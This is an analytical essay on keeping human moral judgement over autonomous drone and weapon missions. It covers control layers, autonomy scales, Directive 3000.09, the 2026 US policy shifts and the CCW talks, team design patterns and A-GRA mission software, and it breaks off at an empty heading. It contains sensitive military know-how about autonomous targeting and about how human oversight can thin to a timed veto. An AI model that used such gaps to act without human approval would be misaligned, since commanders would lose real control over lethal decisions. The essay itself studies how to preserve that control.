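# Dividing low-level and high-level autonomy so that people keep moral judgement over mission decisions

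## What is being separated, and who asks for it

A modern surveillance drone can fly most of a mission by itself. Its software holds height and speed, corrects for wind, steers around a radio mast and keeps the camera on a moving truck. Suppose the truck stops beside a village market, and the picture is too poor to show whether the men unloading it are carrying rifles or farm tools. A lower pass would probably show which, but it would also put a few hundred civilians close beneath a loud drone that might crash. Many engineers, officers and lawyers want to divide the work here, so that a person decides whether to make the low pass and the drone works out how to fly it.

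A machine with *low-level autonomy* controls how it carries out a task, which includes steering, stabilising itself, avoiding obstacles and following a track. *High-level autonomy* means the machine also chooses what to do, such as which goals to pursue, which target to attack and whether to continue. The proposal is to give machines plenty of low-level autonomy but let people decide what to do. Engineers also use scales with many more steps, but these two terms are enough to describe the proposal.

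A *mission decision* is a choice that sets or changes the purpose, target, acceptable harm or end of a mission. The low pass counts as one because it changes how much risk and intrusion the mission may impose on bystanders. Such a decision may belong to the *operator*, who works the system during the flight, or to the *commander*, who ordered the mission and is responsible for it.

Such a decision calls for *moral judgement*, the weighing of values that conflict in a particular situation. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, retell a case from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in and aim at the fighters directly,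 or withdraw. Each choice strikes a different balance between the soldiers' safety, the safety of any civilians and the threat from the Taliban. Under the laws of war, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and keep the expected civilian harm in proportion to the military aim, but here those principles "offer little guidance".

The same researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, define a moral decision broadly, as any decision that affects human values. Those values include privacy and freedom as well as life and physical safety. Deciding not to act, or to leave the decision to someone else, can also be a moral decision. By that definition, the low pass over the market is a moral decision even though the drone is unarmed.

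### Deciding early and deciding late

The commander could decide the drone's case the day before by forbidding flight below 150 metres over any inhabited place. This is *prior control*, in which people decide before the situation arises and the machine carries out the decision later. Alternatively, the operator could look at the picture when the truck stops and decide then. This is *real-time control*.

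Prior control leaves time to think, but the earlier people decide, the less they know about the circumstances. Real-time control lets a person consider the circumstances, if information about them arrives, but may leave no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise designers to have people make moral decisions as early as possible and to keep a real-time channel for late corrections. Armies already work roughly like this. One analysis that they cite counts 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack. Different people decide at each stage, so a machine would not be replacing a single moral decision-maker.

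Prior control also makes the line between the two kinds of autonomy hard to draw, because a machine that acts alone may be carrying out a human decision or making its own. Few people would say that a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship a crew aimed it at. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound has a little more latitude, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat has more still. Van Diggelen and colleagues place these cases on a spectrum and concede that nobody can define the boundary sharply, so experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

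The wording of an instruction can determine whether the drone is left with a moral decision. "Stay above 150 metres over the village" leaves it nothing to interpret, while "Do not disturb civilians more than necessary" would leave the moral question to the drone, even with identical hardware and flight software. Functions that look technical can also have moral consequences. A person may shoot at a contact because software earlier in the chain labelled it hostile, even though the software itself fires at nobody.

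Military writers often describe the division by a person's place in a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking targets. A person is *in the loop* when the weapon attacks only targets that the person has selected. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is *out of the loop* when the weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. These terms don't describe how much the person knows or how long they have to decide. They can also mislead, because a missile that nobody can recall after launch still counts as having a human in the loop if a person chose its target.

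### Why armed forces want autonomy at all

Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces don't want to keep a person at the controls throughout: broken communication links, the fast pace of operations and the large number of machines. Each of these also takes away something that human judgement needs.

Most drones depend on a continuous radio link. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this the shared weakness of today's unmanned systems in *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. For this reason, automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. It is less clear how much further anyone has gone. The paper says that nobody has fielded complete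 autonomy on board a drone and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but it later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

A machine that can operate without a communications link is most useful when nobody can reach it. People can then no longer control it in real time, so their earlier decisions have to suffice. If a market was empty when the commander approved a drone's flight but full when jamming began, no one can tell the drone that the situation has changed.

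Tempo can be a problem even when the link is perfect and the person is wide awake. Attacks on computer networks run at machine speed, and a hypersonic missile leaves its defenders very little time. In such conditions, a person can keep the formal right to decide without being able to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its passenger in a dangerous situation on the motorway. The worry has spread from defensive weapons to the planning of attacks. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this warning from a Washington hearing on 16 September.

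According to CSIS, a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine or Russia takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who makes the decision. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. No army can staff a much larger force at that ratio, so each person has to handle more drones. If one operator oversees fifty drones and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the operator has twelve seconds per decision, without a pause, even for a case like the Afghan apartment building.

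The United States is planning to field unmanned systems in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the new command is due to reach a first working capability by 1 October 2027. It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and its approved mission includes "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion.

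### The words people use

The demand is best known as *meaningful human control*, the idea that people should have the time, information and authority to make the moral decisions themselves. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross also uses the phrase in its call for binding limits on these weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues interpret it strictly to mean that humans make all the moral decisions, though machines may carry out decisions that people have already made.

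Governments and NATO describe the human role in different terms, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several versions. Forty-two states asked for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain uses "appropriate human oversight" in one defence publication, while the wider doctrine around it refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment".

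The terms "control", "oversight" and "judgement" suggest different roles for people. Control suggests that a person can still direct the machine, oversight suggests watching it, and judgement is something a commander could exercise only once, before launch. A government that expects its weapons to lose their radio links therefore has good reason to prefer "judgement", while one that wants a person present at the moment of attack has good reason to press for "control".

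Some of the demand comes from inside the industry. Anthropic, an AI developer, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 as unprecedented coercion of a prominent US technology firm. In Congress, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand made the moral case that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," as quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

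### Directive 3000.09

American policy rests on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's wording is open to broad interpretation. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. "Judgment" covers the broader choice of how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who studies an area, sets the limits and launches the weapon may therefore have exercised all the judgement the policy requires before the weapon finds a target.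 Under the directive, prior control is sufficient in at least some cases.

In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was then working on defences against drones, told an audience that US policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". When the revised directive came out in 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

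The directive imposes procedural requirements. Senior officials must approve a covered autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Tests must show that the weapon finishes an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stops the attack or prompts the operator for input. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber operations or unarmed platforms, so the drone over the market would not need approval under it.

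The policy came under pressure in 2026. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the department's January AI memo had "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. That conclusion is probably overstated. Months later Liang still described the requirement as part of Directive 3000.09, and in June President Trump ordered an update of the directive, which makes sense only if it was still in force.

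The order came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, which gave the Pentagon 90 days and required annual reviews after that. The revised directive is to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The words "human judgment" do not appear in the memorandum. It does require AI to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". These are real safeguards, but a weapon that was used under a lawful order and could be switched off could satisfy both without anyone having weighed the particular attack.

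A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would protect soldiers and civilians if the revision "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". The 90 days ended on 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from that week, still treated the content of the update as an open question. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text remains the public statement of American policy.

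Congress may write the phrase into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill under which the Pentagon must "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The wording largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Coons text, U.S. Senate (2026), adds that personnel must "consistently monitor" the weapons they deploy. The committee's version would require ways for operators to intervene or end an attack, manual control as a fallback, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. NOTUS observed that the legislation does not detail what the human judgment would look like. The requirements make it possible for a person to step in, but do not specify what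 the person must consider, or for how long.

### Selecting and engaging

All of these rules need a way to tell which weapons they cover. Under the usual test, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS calls this test functional rather than physical because it depends on what the human does, not on how the machine is built. A crude munition that selects which radar station to hit is therefore autonomous, while an elaborate drone that flies itself for ten hours to a target its pilot has chosen is not. Low-level autonomy, however advanced, does not bring a weapon into the category.

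There is less agreement than there appears to be. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a debate in which nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, although he would rather update the Pentagon's categories than replace them. One dispute is over what counts as part of the weapon. Bondar and Mande argue that the choice of target is moving out of the drone and into software that merges sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike. They would count that software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. Rules that cover only the munition would not cover the software that makes the decision.

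States came close to the same problem in September 2026, when the group of government experts that discusses these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on a description. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) examines the change from earlier drafts, which said "functionally integrated" components. Under the older wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another node confirms it and a third fires, the parts may swap roles from hour to hour, so nobody can list in advance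 what belongs to the weapon. The chair of the group held that the new words mean the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

The word "capable" also broadens the scope, because it can cover equipment that merely could contribute to an attack. The American test, however, includes the words "once activated" and "further", which make clear that switching the weapon on does not count as intervention. The Geneva description includes neither, so a government could argue that a person who launches the weapon has intervened.

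This test also differs from the division of labour at the start of the drone example. Mission decisions include whether to accept more risk to bystanders, whether to continue after the situation has changed, and when to stop. A weapon whose operator picks every target can still leave some of these decisions to software, which the test does not cover.

### Geneva and Shenzhen, November 2026

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. Its 2023 instructions were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". By September 2026, more than 70 states were willing to use the result as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

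Supporters of a treaty went into the convention's review conference in November with two timetables, described in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years and a draft by 2028.

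The conference adopted neither. The legal news service Jurist reported that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs the technology. On 21 November, the 128 states instead approved a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is done.

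The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument, criticised the text as diluted and said it delays prohibitions. Ziegler (2026) titled his account *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The group's task has moved forward somewhat, from collecting elements of an instrument to drafting one. But the question on which the conference failed to agree comes back in 2028, and if the consensus rule still applies, the states that refused a treaty this time could refuse again.

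Two of the largest military powers also discussed human control that month, outside the convention. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" for AI, without giving details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase refers to AI in general, not weapons in particular. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "Involved" could describe a commander who weighs each attack or an operator who presses a key every twelve seconds. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement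 released after the talks, so there is no text to clarify the word.

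## Ways to divide the functions

A designer has to decide how people will be involved in each function, however diplomats come to define "involved". Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and ethicists have all drawn up schemes for this, each based on what matters most in their own work. Engineers sort functions by how fast they have to run, and psychologists sort them by the stage of a decision they serve. People who want to regulate weapons sort them by what the person does in an attack. A fourth scheme sorts tasks by whether human values are at stake. The four schemes differ on who should decide about the low pass over the market.

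### By control layer

Engineers often build the software of an autonomous vehicle in layers. The Rational Behavior Model, a design from 1993, has three layers modeled on the chain of command on a crewed submarine.

The *execution level* does the work of the junior crew, who handle the rudders and the sensors. Its controllers compare the actual heading with the ordered one and correct the difference, typically many times a second, and nothing may interrupt them. The *tactical level* corresponds to the officers of the watch. It combines the small corrections into behaviours such as holding a course, travelling to a position or searching an area, which can take minutes or hours. The *strategic level* takes the captain's place. It selects the next behaviour, starts it and waits until the tactical level reports that the behaviour succeeded, failed or was about to break a constraint (a condition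 that must hold throughout, such as a minimum distance from other ships). Then it takes the next step from a plan that people approved before departure.

This division is appealing largely because the levels make decisions at different rates. Nobody can correct a rudder ten times a second, but the kind of decision a captain makes may come up five times a day and can often wait for a person. The two lower levels correspond roughly to low-level autonomy, and the top, strategic level to high-level autonomy. The strategic level is still software, though, so people take part only by writing the plan unless the plan requires the vehicle to stop and ask them.

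A function's speed is also a poor guide to its importance. An evasive turn takes a second or two but can put a vessel across the bow of a fishing boat. A strategic choice, such as which of two empty stretches of sea to search first, may matter to hardly anyone.

### By stage of a decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task by the steps a person goes through in making a decision. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For the drone, that means filming the truck, working out whether the long objects are rifles, choosing to go lower, and flying the descent. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. To measure the degree, they use a ten-step scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978:

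1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
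10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The important change for moral judgement comes between steps 5 and 6, because at step 6 the machine goes ahead while the person hesitates, rather than waiting as it does at step 5.

Describing a system therefore takes a profile rather than a single number. The drone might film and fly almost entirely by itself, suggest what the objects are, and wait for approval before it goes anywhere new. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such a profile mainly by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. Reliability and the risks of a wrong decision come second. Their model is meant for automation in general and includes moral judgement only where it bears on those risks.

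*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment that applied this kind of split to a weapon. Twelve professional pilots tracked, monitored and attacked targets in a flight simulator. They did everything by hand, let the computer find and identify the target while they kept control of weapon release, or left the whole attack to the computer. Their tracking was worst when they did everything by hand, so handing over the search evidently freed some attention for flying. But tracking error doesn't measure whether a pilot who controls only the release would notice that the computer had picked the wrong target.

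People may not work in stages at all. In a reply to fellow researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Their predictions then fail to match what people do in real control rooms. An operator who looks at the truck, guesses, asks for a better angle and changes her mind has gone through the stages several times in no fixed order.

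Researchers are still developing the scheme. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), who work at TNO like van Diggelen and colleagues, started from a NASA framework that already combined an eight-level scale with the military decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They named each level, marked whether it leaves the person in, on or out of the loop, and applied the result to a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one version, the software proposed tasks and the operator selected one. In the other, the operator set goals, and the software worked out the tasks, started on the best one and let the operator step in only afterwards. Two naval experts tried both versions under rising time pressure and had no clear preference.

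The team therefore mixed the levels. The software gathers information and makes a first interpretation largely by itself, then ranks possible actions for the operator. It waits for a person before taking dangerous or escalatory actions, but carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats clear of one another. Two more experts preferred a mix of this kind, bringing the total to four people. Van Tuijn and colleagues call the interaction design a "concept".

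In the mode called "human-approved execution", the software acts when the operator approves or when a visible countdown runs out. An action that starts when the countdown ends is at step 6 on the ten-step scale, so the mode relies partly on a veto rather than approval. An operator who froze or was busy with another boat would be treated as having approved an escalation.

### By the person's part in an attack

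Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) divides human control into five levels, based only on what the person does when a weapon selects and attacks a target. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on such weapons. He adapted the levels from research on how people supervise machines and gave a verdict on each. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* uses the same list with small changes but reaches different verdicts.

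| Level | What the person does | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that a program lists | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | Possible if people chose the target in planning, or in places without civilians |
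| 4 | Can stop an attack on a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable | Possible for defence against incoming shells and missiles |
| 5 | Nothing further | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they settle ambiguous cases at once and invent a story to fit. An operator thinking this way may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, and will probably accept the label if a computer has already suggested "target". Sharkey therefore separates levels 2 and 3, though they look much alike on a screen. Choosing from a list at level 2 can still force a person to compare and think, whereas the single proposal at level 3 encourages them to just approve it. Even at level 2 he worries about ranked lists, because a hurried operator may just take the top entry.

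He also sets conditions for the operator, including full awareness of the target area when the attack starts, the ability to notice what has changed since planning, time to deliberate, active mental participation and a quick way to abort. Taken literally, the first condition would rule out much ordinary artillery fire, because armies have for more than a century fired at places they couldn't see.

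Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, propose if-then rules for setting the level of human control, because they think using one level for every weapon is a mistake. The "if" part describes the mission (defensive or offensive, against people or objects, with targets known in advance or found on the way), the place (above all whether civilians are there) and the way the machine does its task. The "then" part sets the level of control. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells, and its surroundings are orderly enough, a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it. Machines that loiter, learn or swarm are harder to predict, so they require more human control.

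Levels 1 and 2 apply unless states have agreed on an exception. This is prudent, but it depends on a great deal of diplomacy, because states would have to agree on exceptions for particular types of weapon. In November 2026, the same states could not agree on whether to negotiate a treaty.

These rules conflict most directly with what the Dutch government has called the "wider loop", the idea that commanders exercise enough control when they plan the attack. Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer and legal researcher, wrote a chapter on NATO's targeting process for Williams and Scharre's NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*. According to the preface, the chapter explains how each stage of the process includes the necessary human decisions before anyone deploys a system. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accept this approach for fixed targets that planners can map beforehand. They reject it for targets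 that the weapon finds on the way, especially near civilians, because the conditions that justified the launch may change. An Israeli Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars.

Limits on area and time don't satisfy them either, unless the limits are so tight that each choice of target still traces back to a person. They treat the choice as the commander's if a commander fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They treat it as the missile's if a British Brimstone missile searches a designated "kill box" and attacks what it finds there, though they admit this is a borderline case. An early Brimstone could work only in that mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

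### By moral content

Van Diggelen and colleagues classify each task by whether it involves a moral decision. They then show how people and machines divide the work using *team design patterns*, reusable diagrams of who does what and when. In the simplest patterns, a machine does a task with no moral content, or a person does a moral one. The two can also work together on a moral task, for instance when software estimates collateral damage and a person decides. A person can also monitor the machine to make sure it does not take on moral tasks.

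The more useful patterns combine these pieces over time, and van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate them with a surveillance drone similar to the one over the market. In the handover pattern, the drone surveys an area at low altitude, as its orders require, until the person watching notices civilians. The person then takes over, weighs a thorough inspection against the civilians' privacy, and either keeps the drone low or sends it higher. This works only if the person is free to take over and knows what is going on.

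Splitting the task in advance avoids that problem. A person makes the moral judgements before the flight, for instance by setting the 150-metre limit, and the drone does the rest. In one variant, several people make the prior decisions, as in a chain of command. In another, a person decides beforehand and then reviews the decision at the last moment, when the facts are known.

The machine could also make some of the moral judgements itself. In the most ambitious pattern, the drone uses a computational model of morality to choose its own height without a briefing. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the technology immature and note that some people consider it incompatible with meaningful human control, but they do not rule it out. They suggest that if all the values in the model come from people, the result might be called indirect human control, and that this may be the only feasible kind of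 prior control for very capable machines in complicated situations.

In a milder pattern, the machine recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a person. The drone would detect the crowd, report it and wait. This seems to combine the benefits of automation and human judgement, since nobody has to watch a screen for hours and no machine has to decide between privacy and safety.

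In the work that van Diggelen and colleagues describe, TNO had eight soldiers search a building with robot dogs in virtual reality, using a treadmill. The study deliberately left out any artificial morality, so it did not test this approach. Several soldiers said that human control was important but should not add to their workload, as it would if they had to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they couldn't tell what it was doing. The concern about workload favours making decisions in advance, but doing so would not solve the second problem, because soldiers still couldn't tell what an out-of-sight robot was doing, even if it was following their orders.

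### Who decides on the low pass?

Under the layer scheme, the machine would probably decide whether to make the low pass. "Follow the truck and identify its load" is a tactical behaviour, and going lower for a better picture is part of doing it well. The decision would move to the strategic level only if someone had written the descent into the plan as a separate step, or had set a height limit that the descent would break.

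The stage scheme allows two descriptions of the low pass and has no rule for choosing between them. Going lower is an action, so a designer could require approval for it. But it is also a way to acquire information for deciding what to do about the men at the truck, and designers tend to automate information acquisition heavily.

Sharkey's levels don't apply while the drone is unarmed and nobody is planning an attack. But if its pictures go to an armed aircraft, and software labels the men as fighters and presents them to a person for approval as targets, that person is at level 3, which Sharkey rejects. Even then, the levels don't cover the low pass, which could show that the supposed rifles are farm tools.

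Only the scheme based on moral content makes the low pass a human decision from the start. It doesn't specify when the decision should be made, and the timing can change the result. A commander who banned low flight the day before would have spared the market the noise and the danger of a crash, but the ban might have left an operator with a blurred picture and an armed aircraft on its way. An operator deciding at the screen could weigh those risks against each other, if there was time.

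### Mission software, sold separately

The US Air Force is separating mission software from flight software in its *collaborative combat aircraft*, uncrewed fighters that will fly alongside crewed ones. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines how the mission software connects to the aircraft. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, software firms write behaviours with a shared development kit, and the aircraft makers then integrate this mission software with the flight software.

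The separation has worked in flight tests. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (February 2026) reported on tests that combined software and aircraft from different companies. RTX Collins supplied the software for General Atomics' YFQ-42, and Shield AI supplied it for Anduril's YFQ-44. Open Arsenal's project web page, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, lists a flight in which the Anduril aircraft switched from Shield AI's program to Anduril's own in mid-air. On another flight, a person on the ground sent commands to the General Atomics aircraft for more than four hours.

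Production is following quickly. In June the Air Force awarded separate contracts for aircraft and mission software, according to D'Urso (2026) in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. Anduril and General Atomics will build the aircraft, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026) reported that three other firms were still competing to supply the autonomy software. A third aircraft, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, has since made its first fully autonomous flight, according to Stassis (2026) in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*. A few weeks earlier, Air Force officials said they intended to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032.

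The main purpose of the separation is commercial. Colonel John Dayton presented the plan at a conference, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*. The Air Force's slogan for it is "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately". In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich says the tests prove that "we are not locked into a single solution or a single vendor". The service has also published the standards openly. ExecutiveGov reports that this is meant to give companies a blueprint for fitting their products into the service's weapons.

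The division also serves a technical purpose by letting engineers update the "AI pilot" without changing the safety-critical flight software, and move it to another aircraft in hours instead of months. Neither the Air Force's announcement nor the project page gives protecting human judgement as a reason.

A-GRA's line between the mission and the flying runs close to the one between high-level and low-level autonomy, but A-GRA has software on both sides of it. A person may direct the mission software closely, as the operator did for those four hours, or give it a goal and leave, and the standard would allow either. Separating the mission from the flying therefore doesn't by itself keep a person in charge of the mission.

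A standard interface could still help, because it is a convenient place to record what the mission software orders the aircraft to do, or to block orders that break a limit. But it could also do harm by making the mission software easier to replace. A commander who has learned over months how one program interprets an order to escort a bomber has to learn it again when the program changes, and the project page advertises updates that reach the whole uncrewed fleet at once. Prior control depends on people knowing how the machine will interpret their instructions, which is harder in a market where mission software changes quickly.

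### Does steering have moral weight?

Sorting the functions is much harder because probably all of them raise moral questions. Suppose a drone can get past a radio mast by going left over a school or right over a river. A planner designed only to save battery power may route it over the school, which affects who is underneath if the motor fails. Altitude affects how much noise the people below hear and how clearly the camera captures their faces. Object recognition may be the most serious case, because labelling an object as a rifle on a screen can lead to someone being killed.

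Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision so broadly that the choice between the school and the river would count as one, yet they give locomotion as an example of a task that is not morally sensitive. The definition and the example are consistent only if a task's moral sensitivity depends on the situation, so that steering is morally sensitive over a school but not over the sea.

One reply is that the drone carries out a moral decision without making one. Someone can give the planner a penalty for flying over people, and the planner then applies that person's judgement at every mast. This is prior control, and it's a good answer for foreseeable cases. But that person is often an engineer at a supplier who set the penalty long before the mission, with no particular village in mind. The commander may not know the penalty exists. Once the Air Force can swap mission software between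 flights, the penalty may change without anyone in the chain of command having thought about it.

Another reply is that moral weight comes in degrees, so people should decide where the stakes are high and leave the rest to the machine. A bus driver who changes lanes, for example, alters the risk to a cyclist very slightly, and the decision needs no wider deliberation. Van Tuijn and colleagues take this view when they let authority vary with the sensitivity of the action and allow planners to lock critical tasks to the human-approved mode before the mission. But an action's sensitivity also depends on circumstances that planners in port cannot always foresee. Keeping two boats apart is routine in open water, but if the manoeuvre points one of them at a foreign warship, the warship's captain may see the start of an attack.

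The drone could detect such changes itself and alert a person, as in TNO's flagging pattern, but only if it can recognise a market, and recognition was one of the functions in question. If it mistakes the stalls for parked lorries, it raises no flag, and an operator who relies on flags has no reason to look. Engineers could make it flag anything remotely doubtful, but an operator with fifty drones would then again have only twelve seconds for each decision.

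The law offers a more practical test, which doesn't require any function to be free of moral content. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, argues that people must be able to intervene enough to meet their normal obligations under the laws of war. The test is whether the people responsible could still meet those obligations if the machine performed the function alone. Holding a drone steady in a crosswind passes this test easily. But if software decides who counts as a fighter and nobody can check it, the commander can't reliably distinguish fighters from civilians, so a person has to stay involved in recognition, however technical it looks.

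For weapons, this is probably the strongest reply, because it sorts functions by a duty someone already has. It is less useful for the unarmed drone, whose low pass may frighten a few hundred people without breaking any rule of war. It also sets only a minimum, so a commander in a case like the Afghan apartment building could satisfy the law and still choose badly.

Because of this objection, commanders can't treat the low-level layer as purely technical and ignore it. The division of labour is still defensible, since people can keep the mission decisions and also set the rules by which the machine steers. For the drone, they would set a minimum height over inhabited places and a penalty for flying over people, and the commander would be able to read and change both numbers.

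## Writing the commander's decisions into mission orders

A commander who has set a minimum height and a penalty for flying over people still has to decide which places the drone should search, in what order, and what it should do if its camera fails or if it can't see the truck without breaking the height limit. A human crew would get these decisions as written orders and fill the gaps with common sense or a radio call. A drone out of radio contact can't get clarification, and people don't want it to improvise, so its *mission orders* (the human-approved description of goals, order of tasks and constraints that it executes) have to be complete before it leaves.

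The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in Monterey, California, has worked on such orders since the 1990s, mostly for small unmanned submarines. Its researchers think people do the moral thinking when they write and approve the orders, so a robot doesn't need an artificial conscience. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) argues that military units already do dangerous work by following orders with limits attached, and that a robot can follow orders of the same kind.

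### Goals, constraints and endings

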